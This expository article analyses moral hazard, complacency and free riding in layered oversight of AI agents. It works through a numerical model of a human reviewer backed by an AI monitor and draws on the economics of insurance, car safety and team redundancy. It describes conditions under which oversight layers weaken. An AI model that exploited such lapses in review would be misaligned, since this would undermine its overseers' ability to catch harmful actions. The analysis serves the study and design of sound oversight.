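# Moral hazard and reliance in multi-layer AI oversight

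## What layered oversight is and what moral hazard means in it

Layered oversight is the practice of checking an AI system's work several times, by different means, so that an error does damage only if every check misses it. Each layer is a person, model or institution that can stop or correct a harmful action. For example, a person may review what the system proposes to do, a second program may scan the same proposal, and an organisation or regulator may review the records of both checks and change the rules. However, someone who knows that another check exists may look less carefully, and the layers together then protect less than their number suggests.

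People still do much of the oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps), cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. Of these systems, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

There is less agreement on what the person in such a system should do. In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met to seek common ground at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting framework. Its working definition treats human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor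 the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a person who signs off every proposal without lowering the chance of harm provides no effective oversight.

The framework also splits oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient (real-time oversight), a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients and retrains the model (systemic oversight), and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining (compliance oversight). In a second case, an AI system that scores job interviews, the group noticed that responsibility might diffuse across two formally designated overseers. This is a small example of the problem of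 layered oversight, though the group identified the risk on paper and did not measure anyone's behaviour.

### A reviewer and a monitor

In a simple example, a company uses an AI agent that proposes actions, such as sending a payment or changing a database. A human reviewer approves or rejects each one. Approved actions then go to a monitor, a second AI system more capable than the reviewer, which can block them. The reviewer is the overseer, whose vigilance is in question, and the monitor is the backstop, which people expect to intervene if the overseer fails.

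| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate: the probability that an action reaching the reviewer is harmful | 2% |
| L | Loss from a harmful action that every layer misses | $1,000 |
| s | Share of that loss that the reviewer bears | 4% |
| k | Constant in the reviewer's cost of effort | $1 |
| e | Vigilance, from 0 (no checking) to 1 (full care) | the reviewer's choice |
| β | Catch rate: the probability that the monitor stops an error the reviewer has let through | varies |

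If nobody checks anything, the company can expect to lose 2% of $1,000, or $20, on each action, and the reviewer bears 4% of that, or 80 cents. To keep the arithmetic simple, e is both the reviewer's level of vigilance and the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and the reviewer pays nothing for an error the monitor later catches. Vigilance costs the reviewer ke²/2 per action. With k at $1, full vigilance costs 50 cents and half vigilance costs 12.5 cents.

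The 4% can stand for a lost bonus, a reprimand or the discomfort of having approved something harmful. That discomfort may depend on how the company designs the system. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers a person who oversees delivery drones and whose software rules out the most dangerous control options. The restriction makes crashes less likely, but it also weakens the causal link between the overseer's actions and any crash, and with it the overseer's moral responsibility. If a backstop affects people in the same way, installing one lowers s as well as the chance of a loss. The example holds s fixed, so it may understate the backstop's effect.

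### What economists mean by moral hazard

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. A driver with collision cover has less reason to drive carefully, because the insurer will pay for much of the damage. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics also calls the problem "hidden action", which is a more informative name because the problem arises from what the insurer cannot see. It cannot watch every journey, so it cannot make payment conditional on careful driving, and the policy covers careful and careless drivers alike.

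Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, wrote that moral hazard may arise when people share a risk and their private actions affect the probabilities of the outcomes. He named insurance, labour contracts and the delegation of decisions as common cases. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) credited the economist James Mirrlees with the first general treatment of the case where one party works for another, as an employee does for a manager or a doctor for a patient. In this case, effort beyond some base level is a burden to the party doing the work, and the other party can measure performance only imperfectly.

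The reviewer fits this description closely, because the company can count approvals but cannot easily see whether anyone read the proposals. A reviewer who approved every proposal without reading any would still be right 98 times in 100.

Some writers use the term more loosely, for any change in behaviour that follows from being insured, including the extra medical care that patients ask for when someone else pays. Others apply it to banks that take large risks because they expect a government rescue. The term also suggests blame, a connotation that economists mostly reject. The Incidental Economist's *Moral hazard* quotes Mark Pauly's 1968 remark that the problem has "little to do with morality", but adds that the term still has great moral and ideological influence. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) connects it with American disputes over welfare, tort liability and health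 policy about how far people who suffer are responsible for their own condition.

For oversight, it is useful to define moral hazard narrowly, as taking less care because someone else bears the loss or prevents it, when nobody can observe that care and contract for it. The words "or prevents it" are added to the usual narrow definition because an insurer pays after an accident, whereas a working monitor stops some accidents from happening. Where the monitor does prevent harm, some reduction in the reviewer's care may be what the company should want.

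### Why vigilance falls

Suppose that the company installs the monitor and the reviewer begins to miss more errors. A weaker incentive is one possible cause. Without the monitor, full care saves the reviewer 80 cents an action and costs 50. With a monitor that catches 90% of what gets through, the reviewer's expected loss from not checking falls to 8 cents, so full care is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer. It is still worthwhile for the company, which otherwise faces an expected loss of $2 an action, against the same 50 cents of effort. The reviewer's interest now conflicts with the company's, and because the company cannot see the reviewer's effort, this is moral hazard in the strict sense. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same calculation among people who review AI-written code, for whom shallow review is a rational response when the consequence of a missed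 defect feels remote, even if they mean to be careful. Employers can make the problem worse, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output.

If incentives are the cause, the reviewer's vigilance should recover soon after the company raises their share of the loss or announces that the monitor is out of service for the day. A false announcement should work as well as a true one, because vigilance would depend on what the reviewer believes about the monitor.

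If the monitor catches 99% of errors, the remaining loss is 20 cents an action. The company itself would not pay 50 cents for full care to prevent that loss, though some lesser degree of care may still be worthwhile. A less vigilant reviewer is then part of a sensible division of labour. The reviewer is relying on the monitor. Reliance means acting on the assumption that another layer works, and whether it is justified depends on how well that layer does work. The same reduced vigilance would be a mistake if the monitor caught only half of the errors.

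Under a sensible division of labour, by contrast, the reviewer would shift attention to the kinds of action that the monitor handles badly, and the company's combined losses and review costs would not rise. Making the reviewer bear the whole loss would not restore full care, because the extra care was not worth its cost to anyone.

Telling the two apart requires a benchmark for how much attention would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* builds one for a flight simulation in which people perform several tasks and a machine performs one. The model uses a cost function to score each way of dividing attention, so what participants did can be compared with the best they could have done. In this model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from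 earlier experiments, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable scored worse on monitoring. By this measure, their monitoring was not simply a sensible response to a good machine. A low detection score could not have supported this conclusion, though the conclusion does depend on the cost function.

Vigilance may also fall without anyone choosing to lower it. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants who try to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These tend to be the rare and hard tasks of noticing that the automatic system has gone wrong and taking over. Yet months of watching a machine run smoothly erode the skills needed to take over. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*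 (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments that Mackworth reported in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to judge those decisions is, in her words, "an impossible task".

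Researchers call one form of this failure automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less well because it has seemed reliable, whether or not any incentive is involved. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This makes complacency somewhat harder to distinguish from moral hazard, since a person who turns to the manual work may be partly choosing to neglect the machine.

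Recent work on AI agents also considers the number of requests that reviewers receive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard program that sends its human reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the volume of requests makes the reviewer it depends on less effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's point and argues that overseeing itself wears down the abilities that oversight needs.

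If a reviewer's attention is fading, detection should decline over a shift and recover after a break. Higher stakes would help little, because the cause is not a lack of motivation. The reviewer might not notice the decline.

Missed errors are not enough to show low vigilance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, however much effort they put into them.

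### Who checks first

In much of the research on complacency, unlike in the example, the machine checks first and the person sees its result, as when a program marks suspicious regions on a scan before a radiologist reads it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined what happens the first time such an aid fails after a period of working correctly. They distinguished automation bias, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice, from complacency, in which the aid gives no advice when it should and the person fails to notice. Many approval gates for AI agents also put the machine first, with a program that picks out risky actions and sends them to a person.

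In the example, the person checks first and the machine serves as a backup. This design is also old. Bainbridge discussed machines that counteract human error, from simple hardware interlocks to complex computation, and advised that such checks should usually examine the effects of an action.

In theory, it hardly matters whether the monitor or the reviewer goes first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and never blocks a harmless one. If the monitor goes first, it removes 18, and the reviewer has to find the other 2 among the remaining 982 actions. Each one the reviewer misses costs $1,000. If the reviewer goes first, there are 20 to find among 1,000, but each miss costs only $100 on average because the monitor usually catches it. Either way, the reviewer could prevent $2,000 in losses, so a purely calculating reviewer would take about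 the same care.

A human reviewer's task is very different before and after a monitor. Reviewing after it means looking for one harmful action in about 490, and Bainbridge expected people to fail at this kind of watching. It is easier to stay attentive when reviewing first, because one action in 50 is harmful. Only a reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict can copy it. Users of an aid come to trust it by seeing its advice case by case, whereas a reviewer who goes before the monitor may never learn which errors it caught, and may know its catch rate only from what the company says.

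A finding that people detect fewer errors after a machine has given the all-clear combines three effects: errors are rare, people adopt the machine's answer, and they have come to trust it over many cases. A reviewer who works before the monitor avoids some of these effects and might stay more alert than the experiments suggest. But unlike the radiologist, that reviewer knows that something else makes the final decision, and so could take less care. Only experiments in which the person reviews before the monitor can show which effect is larger.

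## How an expected catch changes one overseer's effort

A reviewer who works before the monitor has to decide how carefully to check each action. If the reviewer weighs only the effort of checking against their own expected loss, a short calculation gives the best level of vigilance.

### The reviewer's choice

The reviewer bears a loss only if an action is harmful and both the reviewer and the monitor miss it. This happens with probability p(1 − e)(1 − β), and it costs the reviewer sL. Adding the cost of effort, the reviewer's expected cost per action is

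p(1 − e)(1 − β)sL + ke²/2

A little more vigilance reduces the expected loss at a constant rate of p(1 − β)sL, and it raises the cost of effort at a rate of ke, which grows as the reviewer takes more care. The reviewer should therefore keep increasing vigilance until the two rates are equal, at

e = p(1 − β)sL/k

If the formula gives more than 1, the reviewer simply takes full care.

In the running example, psL/k is 0.02 × 0.04 × 1,000 ÷ 1, or 0.8, so the reviewer chooses e = 0.8(1 − β). With no monitor, the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions. The reviewer spends 32 cents of effort per action and still expects to lose 16 cents, for a total of 48 cents. Full care would cost 50 cents, because going from 80% to 100% adds 18 cents of effort and prevents only 16 cents of expected loss.

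*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies almost the same problem for people who correct an AI system's output, such as draft labels for images. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the person finds the error with a probability that rises with effort. In the simplest case, that probability equals the effort e, which reduces the person's payoff by e²/2. The paper focuses on how to pay such a person, and its model has no later check. The example here adds a later monitor through the factor 1 − β. Since p and 1 − β enter the formula only as a product, a monitor that catches half of the errors the reviewer misses reduces the reviewer's effort exactly as much as halving the AI agent's error rate would.

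### When a backstop lets more errors through

The share of harmful actions that every layer misses is (1 − β)(1 − e). The table gives this share for several catch rates, along with the care the reviewer would take if they bore the whole loss.

| Monitor's catch rate β | Reviewer's vigilance e | Share of errors that every layer misses | Expected loss per action | Vigilance if the reviewer bore the whole loss |
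|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no monitor) | 0.80 | 20% | $4.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 30.8% | $6.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 30% | $6.00 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 20% | $4.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 9.2% | $1.84 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 1.0% | $0.20 | 0.2 |

A monitor that catches 30% of what reaches it makes the company worse off than having no monitor. Of every 1,000 harmful actions, 308 go through with the monitor, compared with 200 without it.

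The reason is that the monitor can only stop errors that the reviewer has missed, whereas the reviewer's reaction affects every error. Suppose the company installs a very weak monitor, with a catch rate of 1%. The reviewer was missing a fifth of the errors, so the monitor stops about 0.2% of all errors. But the reviewer's own catch rate falls by 0.8 percentage points, so the share of errors that both miss rises by about 0.6 points. As the monitor improves, more errors reach it and the reviewer has less care left to withdraw. The missed share peaks at 31.25%, when the monitor's catch rate is 37.5%, and then declines. The company does better than it did with the reviewer alone only if the monitor's catch rate is above 75%.

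Even a good monitor helps less than its catch rate suggests, because the reviewer becomes less vigilant. If the reviewer's vigilance had stayed at 0.8, a monitor with a 90% catch rate would have cut the missed share from 20% to 2%, which is worth $3.60 an action. Instead, the missed share falls only to 9.2%, which is worth $2.16. A company that ignores the reviewer's reaction could therefore pay too much for the monitor.

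To see when a backstop does harm in general, write A for psL/k. As long as A is at most 1, this is the vigilance the reviewer would choose alone. Without a monitor the missed share is 1 − A, and with one it is (1 − β)(1 − A(1 − β)). Subtracting the former from the latter gives β(A(2 − β) − 1), so the monitor makes things worse whenever A(2 − β) is greater than 1. This is the case when β is below the break-even catch rate of

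(2A − 1)/A

If the reviewer was catching half of the errors or fewer alone (A ≤ 1/2), the break-even rate is zero or negative, so adding a monitor cannot increase the number of missed errors. Above one half, the more careful the reviewer was, the better the monitor has to be. The break-even rate is 33% for a reviewer who was catching 60% of errors alone, 75% for one catching 80%, and 89% for one catching 90%.

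These thresholds depend on how the cost of effort rises. With a cost of ke²/2, the first moments of attention cost almost nothing, so the reviewer always does some checking. *Queue & AI* (2026) models review in a congested workplace, where any minute spent on one draft delays every other task. The best review effort is then zero for any draft whose perceived risk of error is below a threshold, and congestion raises the threshold. Our example gives a similar result if effort costs a further 10 cents times e. The reviewer's chosen effort becomes 0.8(1 − β) − 0.1, which reaches zero at a catch rate of 87.5%. With a monitor that catches 90% of errors, the reviewer would approve every draft before it reached the monitor, leaving the company with, in effect, a single layer of oversight.

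### How much of the fall is moral hazard

Some of this reduction in care may be a sensible division of labour. The efficient level of vigilance minimises the sum of the expected loss and the cost of effort, whoever bears them. A reviewer who bore the whole loss would choose this level, so setting s to 1 in the formula gives it. In the example, the efficient vigilance is 20(1 − β), capped at 1, which is full care.

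Full care is therefore efficient until the monitor's catch rate reaches 95%. Above that, efficient vigilance falls quickly, to 0.5 at a catch rate of 97.5% and 0.2 at 99%. Relaxing this much is efficient, so it is not moral hazard.

The moral hazard is the gap between the efficient level of vigilance and the level the reviewer chooses. Without a monitor, the gap is 0.2, because the reviewer bears only 4% of the loss. With a 90% monitor, the gap is 0.92. The monitor reduces the reviewer's vigilance from 0.8 to 0.08 but leaves the efficient level unchanged, so the whole reduction is moral hazard. With a 99% monitor, the gap is only about 0.19, although the reviewer checks almost nothing. To close the gap at a catch rate of 90%, the company would have to make the reviewer bear half of the loss, or $500 for each harmful action that gets through, compared with 5% of the loss if there were no monitor.

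A rise in missed errors does not prove moral hazard either. With a 95% monitor, an efficient reviewer takes full care, which costs 50 cents an action, and nothing gets through. If the monitor improves to 97.5%, the same reviewer takes half as much care and 1.25% of harmful actions get through. The total cost falls to 37.5 cents an action, made up of 25 cents in expected losses and 12.5 cents in effort, even though the company suffers more errors.

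*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same kind of benchmark in a richer setting, where a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to verify the result. The paper evaluates the worker's choice by its value to the institution. If both sides place the same value on success, failure and effort, access to AI cannot make the institution worse off. In the paper's main illustration the values differ, and succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Workers who are poor at verification may then delegate too much and check too little, even without any bias or mistaken belief. A very small difference in verification ability can also separate a worker who verifies from one who does not, so a company might see no decline in care for some time and then a sudden one.

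### When the overseer misjudges the backstop

The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the monitor costs nothing and catches the same fraction of errors regardless of which ones the reviewer misses, which would be false if the two tended to miss the same cases. It also assumes that there is only one reviewer, so nobody can leave the work to a colleague, and that the reviewer is not penalised for a miss that the monitor catches. If the company could penalise those misses too, β would drop out of the formula. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer calculates rationally and knows β exactly, which is probably the least realistic assumption.

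The reviewer chooses how carefully to check based on the catch rate they believe the monitor has, but the damage also depends on its true catch rate. Suppose the reviewer believes the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, but it catches only 50%. Vigilance falls to 0.08 and 46% of harmful actions get through, compared with 30% if the reviewer had known the true rate and 20% with no monitor. Given this belief, the true catch rate would have to exceed about 78% for fewer harmful actions to get through than with no monitor. Underestimating the monitor helps the company. If the reviewer doesn't know that the 50% monitor exists, vigilance stays at 0.8 and only 10% of harmful actions get through.

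Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who may misjudge an AI system's ability. The AI attempts each project, and its chance of success rises with its scale. The worker then reviews the output. A longer review is more likely to correct a failure but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger system always increases total output, even though the worker reviews each project less. If the worker overestimates the AI, a larger system reduces total output over some range of scales, because the worker reduces effort by more than the AI can make up for. If the worker underestimates it, output still grows with scale, but more slowly. Underestimation may even raise the firm's profit, since the worker's extra care can offset a conflict of interest between the worker and the firm.

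In the running example, by contrast, a better monitor can do harm even when the reviewer knows its catch rate. The results differ because Qi and Wang's worker collects the full reward for each success, while the reviewer bears only 4% of each loss. If the reviewer bore the full loss and knew β, a better monitor would always lower the total cost. So a backstop can backfire because of a conflict of interest or a mistaken belief, and correcting the reviewer's belief solves only the second problem.

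Experience may not correct the belief. Qi and Wang point out that the feedback is noisy because an AI system's performance varies across tasks, and that new models arrive within months.

The catch rate may also change without warning. If a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions silently stops working, a reviewer with a vigilance of 0.08 lets 92% of them through. If the company announces the failure, the formula predicts that the reviewer's vigilance will return to 0.8 at once, assuming the reviewer can still do the work.

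Gan and Gan (2026) drop that supposition in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, an organisation pays to maintain its staff's checking skills, which decay without practice. A better automated checker makes an extra unit of skill worth less while the checker works, so the organisation maintains less skill. In a numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation, compared with 86.8% for the one with the least informative. But it does no routine practice, and when the checker first fails it detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other. Rebuilding begins immediately and narrows the difference to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

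The loss of skill in this model occurs without anyone being careless or mistaken. The organisation foresees it, and the better checker still lowers its expected cost. An organisation might still want to guarantee a minimum level of detection during an outage. Gan and Gan calculate that guaranteeing 50% detection would add about 15% to the cost for an organisation that bears the full harm and has the most informative checker. These figures come from chosen parameters, not data. As evidence, they cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (a type of precancerous growth) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. The study cannot separate a loss of skill from a change in effort or in the patients.

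### Risk compensation on the road

Economists have debated a similar effect in car safety for fifty years. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other protective features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975 and found that deaths had not fallen. He argued that drivers who expect to survive a crash drive faster and take more risks, which endangers pedestrians. Others named this the Peltzman effect, or risk compensation. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also from 1975, is more cautious and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

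The theory does not determine how large the effect should be. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, describe a driver who values both safety and "driving intensity", which includes speeding and following other cars closely. An airbag lowers the risk of injury from any given way of driving. The driver may take that benefit as extra safety, a faster trip or some of each, and could even end up less safe than before. As with the reviewer, taking less care is not necessarily a mistake. The driver may be better off accepting more personal risk for a shorter trip, although the pedestrians who share the risk are not.

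Most later studies found a partial or very small offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour in data over time, but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

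Seat-belt laws are a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated this work and extended the data to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. The main estimates showed no such rise, though some alternative estimates did, including several that gave populous states more weight.

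Two studies also found evidence of a complete offset. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes, and found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. However, they did not observe how fast anyone drove, and only 16 of the 646 accidents in their original sample involved an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, though racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to trade safety for speed.

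The size of the effect is hard to measure. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that crash tests leave out the driver's response and that police reports cover only people who have crashed. They consider data aggregated by state or region more credible for the few questions it can answer, which favours the seat-belt studies. Their objection also applies to research on automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver has failed to and is the closest counterpart in driving to the monitor. MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* puts the system's effectiveness at 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 and 52% for those of 2021–2023. These figures come from police-reported crashes and do not show whether drivers with the system pay less attention.

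A reviewer may well respond more strongly than a driver. A driver who crashes while wearing a belt still has a wrecked car and perhaps an injury, but the reviewer in the example loses nothing when the monitor catches a miss. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that risk compensation occurs in some contexts but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how effective people believe it to be, what they gain by changing their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four factors make risk compensation likely in a reviewer who knows about a highly rated monitor, has a long queue and decides alone how closely to read.

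The offset can also be expressed as the fraction of the monitor's expected benefit that the reviewer's reaction cancels. This fraction is A(1 − β)/(1 − A), which in the example is 40% for a 90% monitor, 100% for a 75% monitor and 200% for a 50% monitor. For a reviewer who would catch only 30% of errors alone, it never exceeds 43%. The partial offsets found on the road therefore don't rule out net harm from a mediocre monitor placed behind a careful reviewer.

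## Free riding when several overseers choose their effort

So far, the monitor's catch rate has been the same whether the reviewer is careful or careless. But a human backstop may adjust their effort to the reviewer's. If each knows that the other is checking, both may take less care, and each has to guess how much less the other will take. Economists call this free riding, which means sharing in the result of a joint effort while leaving the effort to others.

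### A second reviewer

Suppose the company replaces the monitor with a second human reviewer. The two check every action separately, and harm gets through only if both miss it. Each has the same cost of effort as before and bears 4% of any loss. Each reviewer is a backstop for the other, with a catch rate equal to their own vigilance, so the single-overseer formula gives e₁ = 0.8(1 − e₂) for the first reviewer's vigilance and e₂ = 0.8(1 − e₁) for the second's. Both equations hold only when each reviewer's vigilance is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer can gain by changing only their own vigilance.

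A single reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions, while two together miss 30.9%. Each reviewer is still better off with two, because their expected cost, including effort, falls from 48 cents per action to 35. With n reviewers, each one's vigilance e satisfies e = 0.8(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of reviewers | Vigilance of each | Share of errors that all of them miss | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|
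| 1 | 0.80 | 20.0% | $4.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 30.9% | $6.17 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 28.2% | $5.64 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23.5% | $4.70 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 20.3% | $4.06 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 19.0% | $3.81 |

The missed share rises only when the company adds the second reviewer. Each further reviewer reduces it a little, but the company needs eight to miss a smaller share than it did with one.

Adding a second reviewer does help when reviewers are less careful. If each bore only 1.5% of the loss, one reviewer alone would catch 30% of harmful actions and two together would catch 41%. In this model, a second reviewer helps if one alone would catch less than about 62%.

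The company might instead decide that two people who share a job should share the blame, and make each bear 2%. Each reviewer's vigilance then falls to 0.29, and 51% of harmful actions get through. In this case, the Dagstuhl group would be right to worry about responsibility diffusing across two designated overseers.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether people free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and compares three "technologies", or rules that turn separate efforts into a common result. Varian uses the example of a city defended by walls. Under total effort, the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' work on one wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the wall's lowest point, and so on the smallest effort. Under best shot, there are several walls and safety depends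 only on the highest.

In Varian's model, person i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts, and P is the probability that the system works. Each further unit of effort raises P by less than the one before, so for each person there is a level of F beyond which more effort is not worth its cost.

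Suppose this level is ten units for Ann and six for Bob. Under total effort, Ann supplies all ten. Bob already has more protection than he would work for, so he supplies nothing. In general, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. The total is still too low, because Ann ignores what Bob gains from her work. Ann may also be the wrong person to do it. If she works only because she has more at stake, Bob might have done the same job at lower cost. The outcome is the same under best shot.

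Under weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because a person who does less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. But effort beyond the other person's level is wasted, so Ann and Bob match each other. Any common level from zero to six is an equilibrium. Bob sets the ceiling because he has the lower ratio of benefit to cost. Varian considers six the likely outcome, since both prefer it to anything lower.

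Suppose harm gets through a stack of oversight layers only if every layer misses it. If the layers err independently, their miss rates multiply, so halving any layer's miss rate halves the harm that gets through. This is closest to the total-effort case, in which protection depends on the sum of the overseers' efforts. If the layers look for the same things in the same way, the stronger layer catches everything the weaker one does, and the stack is closer to the best-shot case, in which protection depends only on the greatest effort. In both cases, some overseers have a reason to leave the work to others.

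The weakest-link model fits a chain that fails if any one reviewer fails. For example, the two reviewers might handle separate requests, and someone who wants a harmful request approved might always send it to the less careful one. In the running example, any common level of vigilance from 0 to 0.8 is then an equilibrium, and the company has to get both reviewers to expect the highest of these levels from each other.

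Adding people also affects the two structures differently. When some people find checking easier than others do, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which helps under total effort, but also someone who finds it hard, which hurts under weakest link.

Varian also lets people act in turn, with the second seeing how much the first has done. The first can then do nothing and leave the second to make up for it. He finds that when reliability depends on total effort, acting in turn never makes the system more reliable than acting at the same time, and may make it less so. If people do act in turn, the system is most reliable when the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost goes first.

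The running example gives a more favourable result. If the second reviewer could see the first one's effort, the first would do no checking, the second would choose a vigilance of 0.8, and 20% of harmful actions would get through instead of 30.9%. The results differ because each unit of effort is equally burdensome in Varian's model, so the way people divide a given total does not matter, whereas in the example one careful reviewer catches more than two half-hearted ones. But the company would be paying two reviewers for the work of one. Also, a second reviewer who sees only an approval cannot tell how much care went into it.

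### When more overseers still help

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, gives a general condition for when extra overseers make a system less reliable. In his model, n people guard a system against an error that occurs with probability p. The system crashes only if everyone misses the error, and each person then pays a penalty B. Write m for each person's probability of missing an error (1 − e in the running example) and c(m) for the cost of keeping it that low. Each person reduces m until a further reduction costs as much as it saves:

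pmⁿ⁻¹B = −c′(m)

The left side is the saving from missing slightly less often. Adding people reduces this saving, because a colleague will probably catch the error anyway. Each person therefore misses more often, and the probability of a crash, pmⁿ, can rise or fall. Cheng shows that adding people lowers it only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, m·c″(m)/|c′(m)|, is greater than 1.

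In other words, cutting the miss rate by a further 1% has to cost more when the miss rate is already low. People facing such costs save a lot by relaxing slightly, so they relax only slightly when a colleague joins. If halving the miss rate costs the same from any starting point, the elasticity is exactly 1 and team size makes no difference. Varian reaches the same result for identical people under total effort.

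In the running example, the condition holds whenever each reviewer misses more than half of the errors. A lone reviewer misses only 20%, so adding a second raises the expected loss in the table. With two reviewers, each misses 56%, so adding more lowers it.

Cheng proves that redundancy can backfire, but gives no data or specific cost function for judging how often it does. The running example is probably too pessimistic about redundancy, because it lets a reviewer catch every error for 50 cents, whereas Cheng assumes that the cost grows without limit as the miss rate approaches zero. If the last few errors are very expensive for real reviewers to catch, a second reviewer is more useful than the table suggests.

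The overseers' goals also matter. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or effort levels, and their goals may be opposed to the leader's. Redundancy can help the leader when the agencies' goals differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency's goals are close to hers, and several agencies may then be less effective than one because of collective action problems such as free riding. She may not need redundancy if she can take the task away from an agency.

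The running example shows a similar pattern, although its reviewers want the same thing as the company and differ only in how much they lose. A second reviewer helps when the first has little at stake, but does harm when the first would have done most of the job alone.

### Dividing a loss among a team

One might expect free riding to stop if the overseers together bore the whole loss. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explained why dividing the results among the members does not solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Suppose that n people produce an output worth x, that nobody can see who contributed what, and that a rule pays person i an amount wᵢ(x). The rule satisfies budget balance if the payments always add up to the output:

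w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x) = x

Holmstrom's theorem is that if the best plan requires some effort from everyone, no rule that satisfies budget balance makes the plan an equilibrium.

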